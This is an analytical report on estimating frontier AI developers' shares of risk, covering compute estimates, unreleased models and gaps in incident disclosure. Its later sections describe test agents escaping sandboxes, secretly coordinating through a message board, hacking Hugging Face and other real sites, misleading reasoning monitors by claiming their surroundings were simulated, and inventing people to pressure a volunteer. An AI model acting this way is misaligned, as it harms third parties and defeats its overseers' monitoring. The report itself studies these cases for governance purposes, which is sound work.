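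Some errors raise one developer's estimate and lower another's by the same amount. Google rents chips to Anthropic, and Epoch AI tries to leave these out of DeepMind's total. If it assigns some of them to the wrong developer, the error distorts the comparison between DeepMind and Anthropic but doesn't change OpenAI's share, because the developers' combined total stays the same.

### Which errors cancel

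An error that changes every developer's compute by the same proportion leaves their shares unchanged. If all chips run at 40% of their rated speed in practice, OpenAI's share is still 28.4%.

The H100e unit leaves out some differences between chips, and the resulting errors do not cancel in this way because developers use different chips. If the Trainium2 half of Anthropic's fleet did 30% less useful work than its rating implies, and all other chips performed as rated, Anthropic's share would fall from 19.4% to about 17.2%.

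Ignoring the delay between a chip's sale and its first use causes an error that partly cancels when compute estimates are converted to shares. In Epoch AI's models, assuming a two-quarter delay lowers the compute estimates for DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI by roughly 15% to 20%, but OpenAI's share falls only from 28.4% to about 27%.

A wrong guess about one parent company doesn't cancel at all. Epoch AI's model implies that DeepMind used between 32% and 67% of Google's running chips. With all other figures at their medians, moving from the low end of that range to the high end raises DeepMind's share from 19% to 34%. OpenAI's share falls from 31% to 26%, even though the estimate of its own compute hasn't changed. At the high end, DeepMind's share is the largest of the five.

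### What counts as the total

These are all shares of the five developers' compute, and OpenAI's share of the world's compute is much smaller. If chips took one quarter to install, OpenAI had 10.9% of the 16 million H100e running worldwide. If they took two quarters, only 12 million were running, and OpenAI had 14.5% of them. However, a longer delay also lowers the estimate of OpenAI's own compute, which reduces the 14.5% to about 12%.

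The world total comes mostly from chip makers' sales, so you can calculate OpenAI's share without knowing how Google or Meta divides its chips internally. But the total also includes chips used to recommend social media posts, generate images or run models well behind the frontier. It makes sense as a denominator for risk only if this compute is as dangerous as compute at a frontier developer, which seems unlikely.

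The world total has errors too. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that some of the cloud company Oracle's chips had been counted twice, which inflated the total by about 1 million H100e, or 5%. Until the correction in April 2026, dividing by that total made every developer's share about 5% too low, so a share of 10% would have appeared as about 9.5%. The error did not affect the ratio between any two developers' shares.

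Chinese developers are the most obvious omission from the list of five. Epoch AI intends its project to include leading Chinese labs in principle, but has so far covered only American companies because it knows them better. Estimates of China's compute depend on what they include:

- Chips that Chinese companies own, without smuggled chips or chips rented abroad, make up just over 5% of the world's compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).
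- About 10% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in China, including chips made there, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.
- Adding chips that Chinese users reach through cloud services abroad brings the total to about 2.8 million H100e, more than an eighth of the world's compute, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. Its 90% interval is 1.8 to 4.8 million.

The last of the three definitions is the best for a risk share, because a developer can train a dangerous model on rented chips, but it is also the hardest to measure. Cloud access accounts for about 1 million of ChinaTalk's 2.8 million H100e (range 600,000 to 1.8 million), and none of the four large American cloud providers would tell ChinaTalk how much of their compute serves Chinese companies. Smuggling adds more doubt. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million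 H100e were smuggled into China through 2025. A companion ChinaTalk article also arrived at 2.8 million by estimating how much compute China's AI industry needs, which is encouraging, but ChinaTalk is confident in the number only to within a factor of ten.

If all of China's 2.8 million H100e belonged to frontier developers, OpenAI's share would fall from 28.4% to 19.5%. That overstates the drop, since much of China's compute must also serve other purposes. The five American developers use about 38% of the world's running compute. If leading Chinese developers used the same fraction of China's compute, they would add about 1.1 million H100e, and OpenAI's share would be about 24%. Applying the 38% to China is only a guess.

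Even a figure known to be too low would help, because a minimum for the missing developers' compute sets a maximum on everyone else's share. The Federal Reserve (2026), for example, advises treating data on Chinese computing clusters as lower-bound estimates, because coverage is limited and the sector is opaque.

Other developers may also be missing. Epoch AI doesn't know how much compute Microsoft and Amazon devote to their own frontier models. If a government trains models on its own machines, that compute would appear only in the world total, if at all.

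The world total limits how much all these omissions can change OpenAI's share. On the median estimates, the share is 28.4% if compute outside the five developers carries no risk, and 10.9% if all of it is as risky per unit as OpenAI's. The share stays within this range whichever other developers are counted, as long as compute elsewhere is no riskier per unit than the five developers' compute. The lower limit is slightly too high because Epoch AI's totals cover only five chip makers. ChinaTalk counts about 200,000 H100e from smaller Chinese makers, about 1% of the world total.

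### If risk does not grow in proportion to compute

So far, a developer with twice the compute has had twice the risk. Risk could grow faster than that, for instance because a developer with more compute can both build a more capable model and run more copies of it. A simple way to allow for this is to raise each developer's compute x to a power k:

s_i = x_i^k / (x_1^k + x_2^k + ... + x_n^k)

If k is 2, twice the compute means four times the risk. If k is 0.5, it means only about 1.4 times the risk.

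| k | OpenAI's share at the medians | Bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24.2% | 18–30% |
| 1 | 28.4% | 16–42% |
| 2 | 36.5% | 11–67% |

Squaring compute also squares the errors, so an estimate 1.5 times too high becomes a contribution 2.25 times too high. This is why the bounds widen so much. As k rises further, nearly all the risk goes to whichever developer has the most compute. Since outsiders can't tell whether that was OpenAI or DeepMind, either one's share could then be close to zero or close to 100%.

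Nobody has measured k, and better chip counts would not reveal it. If every developer's compute estimate is off by the same proportion, the error still cancels out of the shares for any k. It would not cancel if risk began only above some fixed amount of compute, because the error could then move one developer's estimate across the threshold and leave another's below it.

### Reporting only what the data allow

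In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, the economist Charles Manski (2026) describes *partial identification*, a general method for problems of this kind. Data partially identify a quantity if, together with assumptions, they narrow it to a range but not to a single value. The researcher first reports the range that follows from assumptions almost everyone accepts, then adds stronger assumptions so readers can see how much each one narrows the range.

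The simplest case is a survey with missing answers. Suppose 80% of the people surveyed answer a yes-or-no question, and half of them say yes. The remaining 20% might all have said yes or all have said no, so the true proportion is between 40% and 60%. A larger survey won't narrow this range if a fifth still don't answer. Researchers often assume that the people who did not answer resemble those who did, which gives exactly 50%, but Manski argues that this assumption is rarely credible outside well-run experiments.

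Google and Meta are like the people who did not answer, since neither says how many chips its AI lab uses. With every other figure at its median, OpenAI's share depends on what one assumes about these two labs:

| Assumption about the AI labs at Google and Meta | OpenAI's share |
|---|---|
| Each uses anything from none to all of its parent's running chips | 20–48% |
| DeepMind uses 32–67% of Google's, and Meta's lab 33–80% of Meta's | 24–33% |
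| Both use Epoch AI's median amounts | 28.4% |

Almost nobody could dispute the top row. The other rows are more precise, but only as believable as the guesses behind them. Manski calls this trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

A second source of evidence can sometimes narrow a range without a stronger assumption. If one method puts a number between 2 and 6, another puts it between 5 and 10, and both are right, the number must be between 5 and 6. This does not help with OpenAI's compute, because the range based on its electricity lies entirely inside the range based on its spending.

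Wide ranges can be hard to use. Manski recounts that the statistician Cochran helped to propose a cautious treatment of missing survey answers in 1954, but by 1977 considered the resulting errors too large to be useful. If OpenAI had to pay its share of $10 billion in damages, the bounds would allow a bill anywhere from $1.6 billion to $4.2 billion, and someone would still have to choose a number. But charging 28.4% would not make the share any better known. Manski's *Acceptance speech* (2026) for a research prize calls such unwarranted precision "incredible certitude" and argues that it also hides the value of finding out more. Learning two percentages that Google and Meta already know, or could work out, would remove most of the range in the top row of the table above.

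Even with wide ranges, we can still compare many pairs of developers, and these comparisons don't depend on the total or on who is missing from it. The low end of OpenAI's compute range is 1.8 times the high end of SpaceXAI's. DeepMind's and Anthropic's ranges also lie entirely above SpaceXAI's. These rankings hold for any k above zero, although very different safeguards could make the company with less compute the riskier one.

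Developers can sometimes be ranked by compute with some confidence even when their intervals overlap. The intervals for OpenAI and Anthropic overlap, but if the errors are independent, there is about a 92% chance that OpenAI had more compute, even without the fundraising evidence. The chance that OpenAI had more than DeepMind, calculated the same way, is only about 62%.

Some decisions depend only on whether a developer's share is above a threshold. If risk is proportional to compute, none of the five has more than half of their combined risk, since the highest upper bound is DeepMind's 44%. If k is 2, however, OpenAI alone could exceed half. A rule that applied to every developer with at least 5% of the five's compute would cover all of them, even at their lower bounds. A 20% threshold would be much harder to apply because, although SpaceXAI is clearly below it, each of the other four could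 be on either side.

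## Unreleased models and AI used inside the companies

A compute estimate shows roughly how much a company can train and run, but not which models it has already trained. Outsiders need that information to calculate a developer's share of risk from its most capable model, because the public may not have access to that model. They usually learn about an unreleased model when the developer decides to mention it.

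### How outsiders learn that a model exists

The best documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but did not put on general sale. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own, so Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the company's first for a model not on general sale, covers the model's abilities and safety tests in more than 240 pages. It also gives the date internal use began, which companies rarely publish. Anthropic's staff started using an early version on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, after a 24-hour review to check that the model wouldn't damage the company's own systems.

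The card is much vaguer about training. It describes the kinds of data Anthropic used, but its section on training gives neither the amount of compute nor a completion date. A completion date might not help much, since staff were using early versions while development continued. The date internal use began is more informative, because from then on the model could affect the company's other work.

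During those six weeks, Anthropic's latest public risk report was out of date. The most capable model it discussed was Claude Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview was significantly more capable. METR, which reviewed the report, noted that the report's claims did not apply to Mythos Preview. Anyone who compared developers in March 2026 by their published risk reports would have judged Anthropic by Opus 4.6 instead of Mythos Preview.

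Leaks provide some of the missing information. For example, leaked information placed Mythos Preview in a new tier of Anthropic models, larger than the Opus models. That suggests it took more compute to train, but doesn't show how much more.

Companies sometimes reveal a model by publishing its results. Retraction Watch (2026) reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. These results are good evidence of what the model can do in mathematics, but outsiders can't tell from the proofs how much compute trained it, when OpenAI finished it,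 what safeguards it runs under, or whether it also helps to build OpenAI's next models.

The cryptography announcement of 5 December 2026 is even harder to interpret. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* disclosed that each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods, so outsiders can't use the results to judge how strong the models are. The companies had told the US government first. According to The Record (2026) in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. At least two governments therefore knew more than the public about what these models had done.

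Accidents can also reveal that an unreleased model exists. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model helped break into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test for which OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safety filters. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that companies may run internal models with fewer safeguards than the models they sell. If so, outsiders can't reliably judge the risk from an internal model by the safeguards on a public one.

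### How far ahead the hidden models are

You can estimate the gap between internal and public models from two numbers: how fast models improve and how long companies hold them back. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons double about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours. If T is the doubling time and d is the delay between internal use and release, a developer's internal models are ahead of its public ones by a factor of

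gap = 2^(d / T)

With a delay of six months, the gap is 2^(6 / 3.6), or about 3.2.

There is little evidence on actual delays beyond the six weeks for Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic released a successor in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's staff had therefore started using a model of this class up to four months before one was released more widely. In an older case, OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further work before it released GPT-4, according to *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026).

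| Delay | Case with a delay of this length | Gap at today's pace | Internal time horizon if public models reach 27 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | Mythos Preview, from internal use to announcement | 1.3 | 35 hours |
| 4 months | Mythos Preview, from internal use to its successor's release | 2.2 | 58 hours |
| 6 months | GPT-4 | 3.2 | 86 hours |
| 12 months | None known | 10 | 270 hours |

These gaps are rough estimates. If time horizons doubled every five months, a six-month delay would give a gap of only a factor of 2.3. Progress also comes in jumps. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview's gains were above its previous trend, so the model was probably ahead by more than a factor of 1.3 during those six weeks. The three delays also come from just two companies, which chose what to publish, so they can't show what is typical.

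If risk is proportional to time horizon, holding models back before release changes developers' shares of the risk only if some developers hold them back longer than others. Suppose there are only two developers, and the best public model of each has a time horizon of 27 hours. Going by public models, each has half of the risk. But if one releases its models after six weeks and the other after six months, their best internal models have time horizons of about 35 and 86 hours, and their shares are 29% and 71%. Going by public models therefore overstates the share of the company that releases sooner. If outsiders know only that both delays are between six weeks and six months, either company's share could be anywhere from 29% to 71%.

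### Whether companies will hold models back for longer

Companies have the most reason to keep models internal when those models can do AI research. In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere about such models. Of the 20 who clearly addressed whether companies would release them, 10 expected companies to keep them internal, 4 expected public release, and 6 gave mixed answers. On a broader question, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding and research systems for internal use.

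The most common reason for keeping a model internal was competition, which came up in 12 interviews. A company that sells its best research model also speeds up its rivals. Scarce compute came up in ten interviews, because chips that are serving customers can't run experiments. One researcher thought $100,000 of compute might do work worth $1 million in AI researchers' salaries, which would make internal use far more valuable than most sales. People in six interviews mentioned the danger of others copying or misusing the model.

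AI companies also have reasons to release their best models. In ten interviews, researchers pointed out that companies need revenue and new investment, and that holding back a good product is expensive. In seven, researchers mentioned that governments might step in to prevent companies from keeping such models to themselves. A few people thought companies would release some models and withhold others. One expected them to train a large model, never release it, and use it to train cheaper models for sale. In that case, the public would always have a recent model from each company but never its best one.

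The proportions aren't a reliable measure of the field's opinion. Only 25 of the 182 invited researchers agreed to take part, the sample wasn't random, and Field and colleagues used an AI model, Claude, to sort the answers into categories. The researchers' reasons are more useful than the counts, and the events of 2026 fit both sides. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities, but released a successor within months.

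Several interviewees expected release delays to differ between companies, which would distort shares based on public models. They contrasted Meta's habit of publishing its models with OpenAI's more closed approach. Some also thought that an AI lab inside a large technology company could afford to hold models back for longer than a small company. If so, public models would understate Google DeepMind's abilities more than those of a company that depends on selling access to its models. This is only a guess, since outsiders don't have a record of release delays over time for any of the five developers.

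### What counts as internal deployment

Charnock and colleagues treat unreleased models and internal deployment separately, because an unreleased model may sit unused and a company may do its most sensitive work with a model it also sells. They call a model *unreleased* if nobody, or almost nobody, outside its developer can use it. Internal deployment, in their wider sense, depends on whether the model does "privileged tasks", such as AI research or maintaining the company's own systems.

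The older definition of internal deployment covers only models that nobody outside the company can use, so it stopped covering Mythos Preview when Anthropic's partners got access. Any work the model did for Anthropic's own researchers would no longer have counted, although the risk from that work was the same. The models that the older definition does cover pose a real problem, though, because outsiders can't test them and so can't tell how much damage someone could do after stealing one.

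Two companies that use their models in the same way could publish very different figures if they choose different definitions. Suppose a company does 30% of its internal inference with an unreleased model, all of it for AI research. It uses a public model for the rest, 50% to write training code and 20% to answer staff emails. The figure is 30% under the older definition and 80% if the company counts privileged tasks. It is 100% if the company counts all the work of any model that ever does privileged tasks.

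### What companies already volunteer

Companies have disclosed some of the tasks they use AI for internally. Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug a training run for Codex itself. OpenAI has also described how it monitors its internal coding agents for signs of misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend. Anthropic has disclosed that staff used Mythos Preview widely in the later stages of its development, often with broader permissions and less frequent human involvement than earlier models had. That is relevant to how freely internal models act, but the comparison is with Anthropic's own earlier models, so it can't be used to compare Anthropic with other companies.

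Anthropic has published the most figures. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their R&D is done by AI itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute, and it gives Anthropic's current values. On the first measure, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI R&D (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). These measures cover much of the information needed to calculate a developer's share of risk based on internal deployment. But an outsider would also need the same figures from every other developer, and all the developers would have to define "leads" the same way.

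The fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview is harder to use. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, found that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The survey had problems with its sample size and with the detail and framing of its questions, and METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

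Counting code avoids relying on people's impressions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so the increase in research is smaller. Kwa (2026) put the figure into several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, so the real gain is lower if AI agents write longer code for the same job. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

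Risk depends more on how much faster the models themselves improve. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at AI that compresses two years of progress into one, a twofold speed-up. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described the speed-up from AI as significant but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, but it also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, which had read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate but left out how close that estimate was to the threshold.

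METR also made its own assessment with access to internal data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with results ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

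| Published figure for Anthropic | What it measures | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | Staff productivity with Mythos Preview | People judge their own speed-up poorly |
| 8 times | Code merged per day, compared with 2021–2024 | A line of code may be worth less than before |
| 26% | Share of AI R&D that Claude "leads" | Depends on what counts as leading |
| About 2 times | Pace of model improvement on well-defined tasks | 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the analysis |

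These figures describe the same company in the same year, but converting any one of them into another would require strong assumptions. If one developer published its code output and another published a staff survey, nobody could tell which of them relied more on AI.

### What companies could disclose

Charnock and colleagues propose a list of facts that every developer should report about its internally deployed models.

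| Category | Proposed disclosures |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models are related to public ones; scores on benchmarks relevant to AI research; the proportion of internal inference that goes to internally deployed models; areas, such as hacking, where internal models are well ahead |
| Usage | The kinds of tasks; whether models work without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days; the proportion of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews, and how |
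| Safety mitigations | Monitoring, logging and human approval; how the company has tried to defeat its own safeguards; results of tests for misalignment and for how easily people can monitor the model |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; rules and reporting channels for staff; which worrying behaviours the company watches for and what it would do about them; how often it reviews its practices; who has access |

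They want a new report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. Reports tied to model releases would miss research that never leads to a release.

Since full reporting would be a burden, Charnock and colleagues pick four priorities:

- worrying behaviours and the planned responses to them
- differences in ability between internal and public models
- safeguards on internal models
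- human review of changes to the training pipeline

Only the last of these calls for a percentage, which they suggest might be better kept in private reports to regulators because it could expose weaknesses in oversight. They also considered asking for the number of internal deployments running at one time, how long each had run and the time horizons of their tasks, but gave these lower priority.

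Those priorities make sense for judging whether one company takes reasonable care, but estimating its share of risk requires amounts. Even if a developer answered all four questions honestly and in detail, outsiders would not know whether its models did ten times as much internal work as a rival's or a tenth as much. The proportion of internal inference devoted to sensitive work and the length of unsupervised work are more useful for estimating a share, but neither is among the four. The proportion would also need to be combined with an estimate of total internal inference, because a company that devotes 80% of a small amount to sensitive work may carry less risk than one that devotes 20% of a very large amount.

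### The case for secrecy, and the replies

Companies have several reasons to keep these facts private, including protecting trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues accept that details of how a company allocates compute could reveal its research strategy, or alert rivals to a new training run long before a release. They answer that companies can give such details to auditors first and publish them after a delay, or publish only broad summaries. This should work fairly well for a risk share, which could use a figure rounded to the nearest tenth.

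Security is a better reason for keeping some of these facts secret. An exact description of a company's monitoring could help a hacker or a misaligned model evade it. Charnock and colleagues say that describing the training methods that shape a model's behaviour reveals few weak points, but that details of the specific safeguards that catch violations should go only to trusted outsiders through secure channels. An attacker would learn much less from a count of models, tasks or hours of unsupervised work than from the design of a monitor.

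Disclosure could also make companies race harder. If one developer revealed that it had moved a large part of its compute to automated research, others might feel they had to follow. Anthropic has withheld information because of a related concern. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused to provide the missing material. White conceded in a letter that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work and described them as a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

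Disclosing how a company uses AI internally raises much more concern about helping rivals than disclosing how much it uses. A competitor that learned how Anthropic gets useful research out of its models could copy the technique, but knowing that Claude leads 26% of the work gives it nothing to copy. Anthropic evidently thought that figure safe to publish. Publishing it could still encourage a race by showing rivals that they are behind, but so could releasing a new model that does well on public benchmarks.

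Charnock and colleagues have a weaker answer to the concern that reporting could embarrass a company. They admit that confidential reporting can spare it bad publicity but can't stop a regulator from finding its practices inadequate. They reply that a company benefits from finding its weaknesses early. That is true of weaknesses that would hurt the company itself, but less convincing when most of the harm would fall on other people. A duty to report could even discourage companies from looking closely at their own practices. Arnold and Llerena suggest minimum standards for risk assessments, so that a company can't avoid a report by skipping the assessment or doing it badly.

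They also suggest letting companies anonymise and combine their reports. Even combined figures would help outsiders estimate risk shares. Suppose a regulator published only the total amount of internal AI work at all frontier developers, measured the same way for each. If one developer then published its own amount, outsiders could calculate its share of that work, even if no other developer published one.

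## How incidents reach the public record, or do not

A company can choose whether to disclose how it uses AI internally, but it can't disclose an incident it never noticed. A count of recorded incidents therefore partly measures how closely each company looks for them.

### From event to record

For an incident to become public through the developer, four things have to follow the event itself. The developer notices that something odd has happened, recognises it as an incident, traces it to one of its models and tells someone outside the company. If N is the true number of incidents, the average number on record is

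recorded = N × p(notice) × p(recognise) × p(trace) × p(tell)

Each p is the probability of that step if all the earlier ones succeeded. A company with an 80% chance at every step would put only 41% of its incidents on record. Victims, outside testers and journalists may add some of the rest.

Suppose developers A and B each have ten incidents. A detects 80% of them, meaning that it notices them, recognises them as incidents and traces them, and it discloses 75% of those it detects, so six are on record. B detects 40% and discloses 25% of those, so one is on record. Anyone who calculates risk shares from the record will assign 86% to A and 14% to B, although their true shares are equal. This error is called *disclosure bias*, and in this example it makes the more careful and open company look six times as dangerous as the other.

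The factor of six comes from the two companies' overall chances of putting an incident on record, 60% for A and 10% for B. If both had the same chance, even one as low as 10%, it would not distort the shares on average. With counts this small, though, luck also matters. At 10% per incident, B has a 35% chance of having nothing on record.

Outsiders see only six incidents at A and one at B. If they assume that at least a tenth of each company's incidents become public, A had between 6 and 60 incidents and B between 1 and 10. A's share of the two companies' incidents could then be anything from 38% to 98%.

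### Who knew what about the Hugging Face breach

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 best shows where the chain can fail, because OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, gives dates for most of the steps. The OpenAI models responsible were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym.

OpenAI's staff noticed warning signs well before the break-in. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an AI agent using an improvised message board where agents in separate runs left notes for one another. The team also saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity in the research network. The staff on call linked it to ExploitGym and the message board, but advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity crashed the internal service that hosted the board, staff found that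 someone had taken administrator-level control of the service. They opened a security incident and took the service offline. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

OpenAI therefore had at least three chances to act before the break-in but failed to recognize them. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or its significance at the time. If a regulator had asked those leaders on 6 July about agents secretly communicating with each other, they could honestly have said they knew of no such case.

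The agents reached the internet again on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and made it public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack run from start to finish by AI agents, with more than 17,000 recorded events. The company did not know which model was behind the attack, and considered both a commercial model with its safeguards defeated and a freely downloadable one. It also reported the attack to law enforcement.

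The victim spoke publicly five days before the developer did. During those five days, the public knew of a serious AI incident that nobody could attribute to a developer, so a count of incidents by company would have left it out.

OpenAI did not yet know that its models were responsible. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later another alert, this time about activity inside OpenAI's own network, led staff to stop the test. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. By matching their evidence, the two companies confirmed within a day that OpenAI's models were responsible, though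 OpenAI might have made the connection from the credentials alone.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that no law required it to do so. In the announcement, OpenAI credited its security team with discovering the activity internally but left out the signs from May and June. A week later, it added that the models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. It also clarified that the stronger of the two models, which it had called "pre-release", was a research prototype it had never meant to release.

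The earlier warnings became public in August. OpenAI's staff described the message board at a security conference on 5 August. The technical report then revealed the June alert and the decision to let the test continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI still did not publish the instructions it had given the agents. Eight weeks passed between the first observation inside OpenAI and its first public admission, and another five before it published a full account.

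There may have been other incidents that never became public. An OpenAI employee told Booth anonymously that related incidents had been happening internally "for a while". The employee also said that OpenAI closely monitors internal use of its coding agent, Codex, but that models undergoing evaluation run on a separate system without monitoring by default. We can't determine the number of incidents from one anonymous source, but OpenAI had already disclosed another. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports that the company said on 20 July it had paused a model that had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

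### The disclosures that followed

Anthropic started looking for similar events two days after OpenAI's announcement. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. Within a day the company found three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations, the earliest in April. It notified the organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. The two organisations it could reach had not noticed anything, so the incidents could easily have stayed unknown if Anthropic hadn't looked.

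The review also missed a fourth incident, from January. While collecting transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic discovered some test runs with internet access that it had not searched, and found the incident among them. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million for Claude to read, and Anthropic found no further case as serious as the four. Anthropic had detected none of the four before OpenAI's announcement, but found and published three within a week and a half of it.

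Sampling explains the low detection rate. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact. If a company reviews one transcript in ten, it has at most a 10% chance of catching an incident that happened in a single run. Three of Anthropic's four incidents each happened in a single run. The other happened in four runs, which would raise the chance to at most 34%.

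Some kinds of incident can also be harder to detect than others. Anthropic later tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found that they would have missed the incident Anthropic considered most worrying, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public site. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors treated this as true. If models often write misleading explanations of what they are doing, recorded incidents may be milder than unrecorded ones.

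Outside testers found more cases. OpenAI (2026) disclosed two on 4 August. In one, Irregular, a security company that tests models for several developers, told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI models had attacked a real website during a test. In the other, the security team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes unauthorised actions by models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. In the most serious case, an agent invented people to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code.

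Meta's case reached the public through the press. The Information reported, from unnamed sources, that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had hacked another company during a test run with Irregular. Meta confirmed the incident on 5 August, according to *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Reuters, 2026). *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta promised a full account once it had all the facts. Two days after the confirmation, US Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) asked Meta when it had first detected the activity and whether any of its models had gained unauthorised access before without the company disclosing it. Without those answers, outsiders can't tell whether Meta would have disclosed the incident if the press hadn't reported it.

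| Event | Who first noticed it | Who first made it public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Hugging Face, 16 July |
| Anthropic models in four of Irregular's tests | Anthropic | Anthropic, from 30 July |
| Anthropic and OpenAI models in AISI's test | AISI | AISI and OpenAI, 4 August |
| OpenAI models in Irregular's test | Irregular, which told OpenAI | OpenAI, 4 August |
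| Meta model in Irregular's test | Unclear | The Information, 5 August |

The second row is the only case in which the developer was the first both to notice the incident and to speak publicly about it. The public record of the other incidents depends heavily on people outside the company.

### A common problem, or more willingness to report?

Part of the cluster has a single cause. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its engineers invented a company as the target for one test, not realising that the name matched a real web address. Internet access was also open by mistake, so models from several developers attacked the real site. Irregular maintains that all disclosures after 30 July about its tests refer to this one issue, not to separate incidents.

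Irregular has an obvious interest in counting its mistakes as one, but the count also affects estimates of each developer's share of risk. If the same faulty test leads three developers' models to attack the same site, counting by developer adds one incident to each company's record, even though the incidents are better evidence about the test than about differences between the companies. Irregular argues that they are weak evidence about any particular model, because the site was poorly protected and most frontier models could have broken in.

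The faulty test can't explain every incident. ComplexDiscovery notes that Irregular had no part in the Hugging Face breach, and AISI had designed its own test and deliberately allowed internet access. But in each case, someone gave a capable model a hacking task with some of its usual safeguards off and did not watch closely enough to stop it straight away. This pattern is good evidence of a problem across the industry.

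The timing of the disclosures is poor evidence that the problem suddenly got worse in July. Anthropic's incidents went back to January, and they reached the public record together because the company had not looked for them earlier. Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular had known that the internet was open. If so, the reports were delayed because Anthropic was unlikely to notice the incidents until it searched, not because it was unwilling to report them. The search also helped others, because Anthropic warned Irregular on 27 July and Irregular notified OpenAI two days later.

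Developers' willingness to disclose incidents may have changed as well. A company probably finds it easier to admit an incident after a rival has admitted a worse one. But disclosure also brought OpenAI legal trouble. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company over the breach in the week it published its technical report, and other states had already asked it to preserve documents. Other developers could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to disclose incidents, or not to look for them.

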